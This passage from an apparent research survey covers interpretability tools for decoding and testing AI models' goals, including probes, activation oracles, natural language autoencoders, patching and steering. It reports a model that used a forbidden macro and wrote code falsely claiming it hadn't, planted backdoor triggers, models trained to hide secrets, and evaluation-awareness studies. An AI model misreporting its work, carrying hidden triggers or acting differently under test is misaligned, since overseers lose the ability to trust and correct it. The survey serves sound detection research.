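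Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. A decoder that knew only the goal's rough direction could do much better, because routes tend to keep heading that way. The model also reasoned again before each move, so the later moves depended on reasoning it hadn't yet done. The decoder may have been predicting the route from information about the grid, without the model having planned it. Bush and colleagues could largely rule out this explanation for their Sokoban agent because editing its decoded plans changed what it did.

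### Patching one layer or all of them

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices, using pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was. They chose pairs in which the two grids had no good move in common and the model made a good move in each. They then ran the model on one grid, replacing some of its activations with those from the other. They made the replacements at the text of the grid, at only the squares that differed, or just before or after the model's reasoning.

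Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts across three layers, including the one where the map probe worked best. Replacing them in all layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the grid text or at the token just before the answer. When the same move was correct in both grids, the replacement left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so replacing activations didn't simply break the model.

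*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on board tasks. Patching layers 13, 17 and 21 left its answers unchanged, and the information about the board became decisive only in late layers. The researchers infer that the information behind each move is spread across layers, though it might also have its effect in layers they didn't test.

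The all-layer result reveals little about how the model represents its goal, because replacing everything the model computed at the text of the grid is almost the same as giving it the other grid to read. Replacing everything just before the answer mostly replaces the answer. Probes can decode the map and the next few moves from this model, but nobody has shown that the representations they use drive its choices. The researchers call the patching preliminary and leave causal links as an open problem.

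### Why a target or a plan isn't yet a goal

In all these studies, the researchers already knew the task and looked for information that an agent would need to do it. Inside the agents, they found information about where the cheese was, which way a box would go, or which square the prompt labeled as the goal. An agent with a different learned goal could need the same information.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach one kind of coloured shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a second kind. They then put two objects in each maze, often ones the agent had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Using a single score for each object for each agent, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally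 mattered more than colour. Agents also remained somewhat attracted to features of their first target after training on the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common.

Suppose a probe finds the red cross in such an agent's activations, and editing the cross's location there sends the agent somewhere else. This wouldn't show whether the agent values crosses, red things or both, or whether it is even more attracted to something from an earlier stage of training that isn't in this maze. Brown and Young learned which by offering the agent choices. To learn this from the agent's internals, an investigator would need to change which objects attract it while leaving its map and its ability to find routes intact.

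In the language model, the goal square came from the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows what the model understood about its instructions. The model's detours to the useless key are better evidence of something it learned in training, because nothing in the task rewarded picking up the key. But the researchers studied the key only through the model's behaviour, and their map probe had no category for it. Future work could test whether the model represents a key the same way as a goal square, and whether removing any similarity stops the detours.

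## Decoding candidate goals from language models

Researchers who studied small agents knew roughly what to look for, because a mouse in a maze has few possible goals besides reaching the cheese or the corner. A chat model could be pursuing almost anything, so investigators need tools that suggest goals as well as tools that check for them. The main techniques differ in how much an investigator has to know before using them.

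| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | A ranked list of words | Nothing except the model |
| Probe or contrast vector | Activations | A score for one property | The property, and examples with and without it |
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A short list of active features | A trained autoencoder with labelled features |
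| Comparison with an earlier version | Activations from both versions on the same text | A difference that another tool has to interpret | A version that lacks the goal |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | A trained oracle and a good question |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description in several short paragraphs | Two more trained copies of the model |

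### Reading words, directions and features

A transformer's last step converts its final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early, to an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix the model uses to produce its output, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. If a model is giving hints about the moon without naming it, "moon" might be among the most probable words. But a goal such as getting a high score from a grader takes more than one word to describe. The investigator might see only "score", which could also mean that the model was writing about football.

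A probe or contrast vector can capture something more complicated, but only if the investigator already suspects it. Heidari and colleagues built their direction for tests from contrasting prompts. Similarly, an investigator who suspects that a model aims to please its grader could write pairs of prompts that give the same task, with only one of the two to be graded. The resulting direction might only track grading as a topic, so the investigator would also need examples that mention grading when the model's answer won't be graded, such as stories about exams. Even then, the model could represent the grader without having the goal of pleasing it.

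Simple directions work well when the concept is clear. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, had an AI agent write 25 sentences for each of ten concepts and used them to build contrast vectors for Google's open-weight Gemma-2-9B. The hardest comparisons were between texts that expressed a concept and closely related texts that didn't, such as code that uses the JSON data format and similar code that doesn't. The vectors had an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.756 for an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose labels had defined the concepts scored 0.693.

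An SAE can suggest concepts that the investigator hadn't thought of, but only ones in its dictionary. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and these labels are often broad. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an SAE trained on general text led AI auditors to features for a Claude model's separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not to the hidden motive behind them.

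Balasubramanian and Feizi suspect that SAEs and oracles do much of their work by looking things up in their training data. To test this, they stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. Their agent finds the stored activations most similar to a new one, guesses their common theme, subtracts a vector for that theme and searches again. On congressional bills and Wikipedia paragraphs, it covered 1.9 times as many of the main concepts as an SAE and 1.6 times as many as an oracle. It did badly on the bills until the researchers added some legal documents to the database. A search for a model's goal would also do badly if the stored text contained nothing like that goal.

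### Subtracting an earlier version

An investigator who has a version of the model from before some stage of training can run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes whatever that training left unchanged. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried this on six models that they had trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. For the text, they used an unrelated request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

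An older method, the activation difference lens, adds the activation difference back into the model to see what it writes, and needs about 100 trial runs to find the right strength. Karvonen and colleagues instead gave the difference to an activation oracle, which needs no such tuning. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, meaning they identified the subject of the training, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful. Higher scores may not have been possible, since most of the models behaved well outside their own subject. But whether the advice is harmful matters most for inferring a goal, and a model trained to give excellent financial advice might produce a similar reading.

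Comparing weights could reveal a goal that is inactive on the text being read. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a model write certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of Norway. Each backdoor was a very simple weight change, with one direction that detects the trigger and another that produces the effect. They trained a second model to take a direction and write text that strongly activates it. For triggers that were ordinary topics, 69% of its texts named the trigger when counting only the better of each direction's two possible signs, and 35% did when counting both. The second model never found a trigger that was a three-digit code. Real training changes weights in far more complicated ways, so finding a goal like "seek the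 corner, except in tests" would be much harder.

All of these comparisons need an earlier version that lacks the goal. If the model acquired its goal before that version was saved, the subtraction removes the goal along with everything else the two versions share.

### Putting questions to an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To use one, an investigator runs the model under study on some text and records its activations at one layer. The investigator then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, the software adds each recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

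$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it. The oracle then generates its answer without access to the original text.

Karvonen and colleagues made their oracles from copies of the models under study and trained them on about a million examples with known answers. In 64,000 of these, the oracle answered questions about the model's hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples came from a model that had been given a secret to keep.

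They then tested the oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep three kinds of secret. The first group played Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, which used the logit lens. Other models followed an extra instruction hidden in code in their prompts. On these, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. It also beat the earlier white-box methods on models that assumed their user was a man or a woman but denied knowing which. On two of the three tasks, it did at least as well as the best black-box method, which had the model complete a sentence like "The secret is".

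Scores on Taboo vary greatly with the set-up. Balasubramanian and Feizi report 80% for an oracle on the same models, but they counted related words as correct, such as "music" for "song". With the same scoring, a single search of their database scored 73% and an SAE 51%.

These results show that an oracle can recover information that a model contains but withholds from its output. However, a secret word isn't a goal. The tests also had an advantage that a real investigation may lack, because the researchers trained each oracle on the original model before a copy of it was trained to keep a secret.

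### How far to trust an oracle's answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) had much less success using oracles on models that nobody had trained to hide anything. About half of the oracle's answers were too vague to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. For example, while the model was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

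The oracle might answer correctly without using the activations as an investigator hopes. It was trained to reconstruct nearby words, so it could recover the text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone reading the transcript could. As a capable language model, it might also be able to answer from its existing knowledge. On topics censored in China, an oracle given no activations answered at least as well as one that had them.

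To control for nearby words in one experiment, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a fact needed to solve it. They gave the oracle activations from identical phrases in both versions, so only the earlier context and the model's internal state differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing information.

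Researchers disagree somewhat about how bad the oracles are. Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracles could barely tell when a model was changing its answer to suit the user. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute this mainly to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". In their own test of the same behaviour, an oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83, because it gave "Yes" more probability when "Yes" was correct. However, Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC and got between 0.55 and 0.60, which a tendency to answer "No" can't explain. They used different prompts, a larger model and only 20 examples, so the difference between the two AUROCs could have several causes.

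Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it questions about the second. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. They also used activations from five layers instead of one and made some smaller changes. Together, these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The oracles' answers became less vague but still often contained made-up information.

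One way to catch made-up answers is to ask repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Of those, 94.3% were right, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on Taboo, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 was useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. The best method was forced choice, which ignores what the oracle would have written and compares the probabilities it gives to each word on a list. The confidence in candidate $j$ is

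$$c_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

where $p_j$ is the oracle's probability of answering with word $j$. With a list of 20 words, accuracy rose from 22% to 59% on one oracle and from 43% to 55% on another. The oracles often had the right word but wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". For each oracle, the half of its answers with the highest confidence was at least 90% correct.

An investigator could do the same with a list of possible goals, but the confidences add up to 1 whether or not the true goal is on the list. If the list contains "help the user" and "follow instructions", and the model's actual goal is to get a high score, a wrong answer will get the highest confidence. Running the same list on a model known to lack the suspected goal would show whether the oracle tends to pick that goal anyway.

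When there is no list of answers to choose from, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 open-ended answers and using the share that agree as the confidence. Five secret words with known answers were enough to adjust this method so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. No similar set exists for real hidden goals, so for goals the agreement is most useful for deciding which answers to investigate first.

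### Describing an activation without a question

If someone asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle might answer yes just because the question suggests it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a specific question that could suggest an answer.

The method uses two models, both made from copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a simple learned transformation.

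Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of words at a time and summarise what a model reading them would probably be thinking about. The verbaliser learned to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. When the researchers skipped this stage, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They then trained the two models together to reduce the loss

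$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation and got a higher reward for those that led to better reconstructions. It also received a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing. The reconstructor learned directly from its errors.

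To measure success, the researchers compared the loss with the error from guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

FVE is the fraction of variance explained, so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, 30% of the error from guessing the average remains, and the unexplained part could include information about a goal.

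NLAs can suggest things that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, NLA descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before it wrote any, and before the user had said anything obviously connected with Russia. So the researchers looked for training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and found some.

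Another NLA output comes closer to describing a goal. A user told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a task. The model used one anyway and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing about a grader. An investigator could test whether the model had the goal of avoiding being caught by the grader, but the description alone doesn't establish that it did.

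What an NLA finds depends on the layer it was trained on. For the Claude model with a hidden motive, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the reward models that the model was trying to please. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not the motive. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a similar problem with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. For six Taboo words, an NLA trained on layer 24 found the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then trained a version that read 28 layers at once, which did better on those words and about as well or better on their other tests.

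NLAs also need a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so even a single transcript is impractical to read in full if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### How much of a description is true

The loss doesn't reward a description for being true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what it does. Suppose a model's goal is to please its grader, but the verbaliser always describes this goal as pleasing the user. If the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into the right activation, the loss would be low, but an investigator would draw the wrong conclusion.

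Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. It doesn't rule out the mistake about the grader, because a description that wrongly says "wants to please the user" would keep that error in translation. The verbaliser's training on sensible summaries makes such a systematic mistake less likely, but those summaries were another model's guesses.

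False statements about the text are easier to study because anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a second model compare the NLA's claims with the text that the target model had read. Claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

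They also counted how often claims made at the final token of each text had appeared at the nine tokens before it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, but they could still be false, since a verbaliser with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was too unreliable to determine whether any single claim was true.

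Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found even more confabulation. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models and found that the input text did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. When a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Even so, a separate model could use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a wrong name can still help identify the right activation.

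These percentages may understate how well the NLA identifies goals. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as confabulated if the text didn't state or imply it, so a correct claim about a plan the model hadn't yet written down would count against the NLA.

It is also unclear whether longer training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in their Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. They limited the increase by training the reconstructor on a range of possible activations instead of a single best guess. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions much more accurate by directly rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

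Some of the information NLAs add is real. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. Its activations evidently contained clues that the model couldn't use when asked directly.

NLAs did less well at explaining why a model made a choice. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they used the NLA's description to judge whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. They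 also cite research by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Investigators have to make this kind of prediction when they attribute a goal to a model, so reading a description isn't enough.

### Checking a reading that has no right answer

No text can confirm that a model privately believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should strengthen or weaken the belief, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed in the same direction. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as test-aware if a grader model found test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

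Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) first compared tests with real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on the company's website. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were about designing evaluations.

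The researchers then steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested, using a vector made from contrasting prompts. On all six evaluations, the rate rose when they steered one way and fell when they steered the other. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry question with four options into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

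Each result on its own has another possible explanation. Tests look different from real conversations, so an NLA that only recognised the style of a benchmark would pass the first check, and probably the third. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so that explanation is less likely there. But the steering vector might add the general idea of testing without changing what the model believes about its situation. Explaining all three results without any belief about being tested requires a more complicated account.

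The percentages themselves mean little. If one description in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts flagged would be

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

The low rate in real use suggests that mistakes are much rarer than this, but the rate still depends on the choice of 50 tokens. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than was explicit in the model's writing, partly because the random tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare situations.

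An investigator could check a suspected goal in the same way. If an NLA's readings suggest that a chat model wants to please its grader, they should mention the grader less often when the prompt says that nobody will grade the answer, and more often when steering strengthens the model's representation of being graded. A reading that didn't change would probably be confabulation or a fixed habit of the verbaliser.

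### Choosing a tool

When an investigator already suspects a goal, a contrast vector or probe is usually the best place to start, because it takes few resources and can be tested on new examples. Jakkli and colleagues' probe for answers that suited the user had an AUROC of 0.77, far above the oracle's, but they measured this on the probe's training data, so it may not hold on new examples. An oracle with a fixed list of candidate goals can provide a second check. The investigator should also run the oracle without activations and give the transcript to an ordinary language model. Both comparisons are quick, and either could show that the oracle adds nothing.

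An investigator who doesn't suspect a particular goal needs a tool that doesn't require a question. If an earlier version of the model exists that probably lacks the goal, subtracting it from the current one narrows the search. Otherwise an NLA or SAE can suggest themes, preferably from several layers, and themes that recur across neighbouring tokens deserve the most attention. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' text-writing model is also useful because investigators can check its output by running the original model on the text and measuring how strongly the text activates the direction. In a test on 334 known concepts, a judge given these texts picked the right concept out of ten 96% of the time, about as often as a judge given an NLA's descriptions.

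Once a theme looks promising, the investigator can write it down as a goal claim and build a probe for it. Because a probe takes little compute, the investigator can run it on far more of the model's activations than an NLA could describe. This might show whether the suspected goal appears only in a few transcripts or wherever the model has a relevant choice.

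## Testing whether a decoded goal drives choices

If a probe detects a suspected goal whenever the model has a relevant choice, this shows only that the goal is decodable. To test whether the goal drives those choices, an investigator has to change the representation the probe detected and see whether the choices change.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions, adapted from earlier work by Harding, for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry the information, the network must use it, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong. If someone replaces the mouse's activations with those from another maze, the network should act as though the cheese were where it was in that other maze.

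### Four kinds of intervention

The main methods all change some of the model's activations and leave its weights and input unchanged. Later layers then compute from the changed activations.

Ablation removes information, most simply by setting the chosen activations to zero. However, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that this always takes a network outside its normal range. Replacing the activations with their average over many mazes usually disturbs the network less. If the mouse then finds the cheese as easily as before, this counts against the claim that it uses those activations.

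Activation patching, which Mini and colleagues used to swap cheese locations between mazes, changes only the swapped activations and whatever depends on them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to test whether the original activations are necessary. Denoising puts the original activations into a run on the altered prompt, to test whether they are sufficient. The two methods can give different results. In one example, an attention head passes on the word "Nobel" and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Noising shows that the words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient on its own.

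Steering adds a vector to the original activation without replacing it. If shifting the decoded cheese location left or right affects where the mouse goes no more than adding a random vector does, the claim that this location drives the mouse's choices is doubtful. A positive result is weaker evidence than one from patching, because the investigator chooses how large a vector to add.

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result an explicit algorithm predicts in advance. The idea comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this theory for neural networks. For the mouse, the algorithm might be "find the cheese, then take the branch that leads to it". The investigator picks the activations thought to hold the cheese's location, copies them from a run in one maze into a run in another,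 and checks whether the mouse takes the branch the algorithm would choose given the copied location. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Low accuracy is evidence against the algorithm, the choice of activations, or both.

The mazes need to be chosen so that each explanation predicts a different move. Suppose the mouse goes right to reach the cheese in maze A and up to reach it in maze B. The investigator copies the activations thought to encode the cheese's location from B into A, where the mouse would have to go left to reach that spot. If the activations encode a location, the mouse should go left. If they encode the move the network had already chosen in B, it should go up, and if they have no effect, it should go right. If the first two explanations predicted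 the same move, the investigator might mistake a copied move for a copied location.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of edit using descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the model rhymed it with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations, subtracted one from the other, and steered the model with the difference at the line break only.

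When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, usually giving "mouse" or "house". Some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the same replacement consistently changed the rhyme. The edit may therefore have failed in Opus 4.6 because it was made at the wrong layer.

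The vector could also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the steering didn't simply break the model.

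Here the edit changed what the model represented about the reward. If the model wasn't choosing based on which numbers the formula rewarded, the edit shouldn't have affected its choice. That is closer to evidence of a goal than the rhyme is, although the model may have used the formula as a hint about which answer people wanted. The behaviour was also fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

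### Three explanations of a decoded cheese location

Imagine a maze with a fork. The cheese is on the left branch, and the right branch leads to a closed gate with the corner behind it. Touching the cheese opens the gate. In 100 such mazes, the mouse goes left 90 times, and a probe can decode the cheese's location from the mouse's activations.

The cheese may be the mouse's goal, or it may be a subgoal that the mouse pursues only to open the gate and reach the corner. The cheese's location may also be an unused correlate, meaning that it is present in the activations but not used to choose moves. For example, the mouse might go left because the left path is wider and wide paths led to cheese in training.

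The table gives the share of mazes in which each explanation predicts the mouse will go left after an edit. All the numbers are invented, including the results in the last column.

| Edit | Goal | Subgoal | Unused correlate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a cheese location on the right branch, in front of the gate | 10% | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| Erase the cheese's location by averaging over many mazes | 50% | 50% | 90% | 57% |
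| Make the network represent the gate as open | 90% | 10% | 90% | 84% |
| Add a random vector as long as the change in the first edit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 86% |

The first edit lowers the share by 69 percentage points, while a random vector of the same length lowers it by only 4, so the mouse must be using the location. If the random vector had lowered the share to 45%, most of the effect could have come from general damage to the network.

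One random vector could have a small effect by luck, so the investigator should try several. If the location didn't matter, the real edit would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test and points out that 20 comparisons are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold.

A random vector is still a weak control. In a layer with 32,768 activations, like the one Mini and colleagues edited, it typically has only about half a percent of its length along any particular direction, so it may barely change anything that later layers use. A stronger control would change the network's representation of something irrelevant, such as a gem, by the same amount.

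Editing the network to represent the gate as open tests whether the cheese is a goal or a subgoal, because a mouse that wants only to reach the corner would then have no reason to fetch the cheese. The invented mouse still goes left, toward the cheese, in 84% of mazes, which favours cheese as the goal. But the edit might not have worked. The investigator can check by actually opening the gate in some mazes. If the mouse then heads straight for the corner, the edit was faulty and the cheese was a subgoal. If it still goes left, it isn't fetching the cheese just to open the gate, but it might want the cheese for some other effect that nobody has thought of.

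### When steering creates the behaviour

Steering a network strongly enough can make it do something it would never do by itself. For example, a chat model steered hard towards pleasing its grader might give flattering answers even if it has no such goal.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from the ones the network normally produces. They also mention published experiments that multiplied the values of features by up to 15. Using only natural values doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that a network's activations at some point are pairs of numbers that always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first number from one and keeping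 the second number from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$$

Both numbers are natural, but the network never produces them together.

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that such experiments are worthless. An unnatural activation is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on what the investigator wants to claim. A company that steers a model to make it more honest may care only that the method works, but an investigator who wants to know the model's own goal has to show that the model reaches a similar state without intervention.

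It is best to test a decoded goal in both directions. If steering towards "please the grader" increases flattery, removing the same representation from an unsteered model should reduce the flattery it already shows. The investigator can also keep the edit no larger than the differences in activations between ordinary prompts. Steering in a straight line can pass through activations that the model never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that follows the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie.

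### Patches that open a hidden pathway

A patch can also succeed through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input to its output. Suppose the input $x$ is the column of the maze that contains the cheese. The hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

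Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 copies only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h + d\,d^\top(h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

Now suppose an investigator patches along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a maze with cheese in column 5 into one with cheese in column 1. The difference between the two activations is $(4, 0, 4)$, and the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces this output by using information from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is otherwise always off. The investigator could wrongly conclude that the network stores the column along this direction.

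Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The prompt describes Mary and John going to a store and John giving a bottle of milk to somebody, and the model has to answer "Mary". It keeps track of which name came first to do this. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. In one block of neurons, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire block slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that later computations can't read, the effect fell to 13.5%, which suggests that most of it had depended on information the model doesn't use. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check only reduced the effect from 140.7%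 to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after patching.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the column, fails the same check, keeping only 20% of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the check ranks it above the correct one. If the investigator rescales what is left of each direction to length 1, both keep their full effect and pass the check. Neither version of the check can therefore identify the right direction in this network.

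The disagreement matters less in practice for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues note that the direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. The direction in the residual stream changed it 74.8% of the time in Makelov and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues also say that a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on different ones, since one trained on a single pair may work only for that pair.

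Another check is to compare the direction with the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If $w$ measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs, and the directions $d_i$ are at right angles and together cover the whole space, then

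$$w^\top\Delta = \sum_i (w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top\Delta)$$

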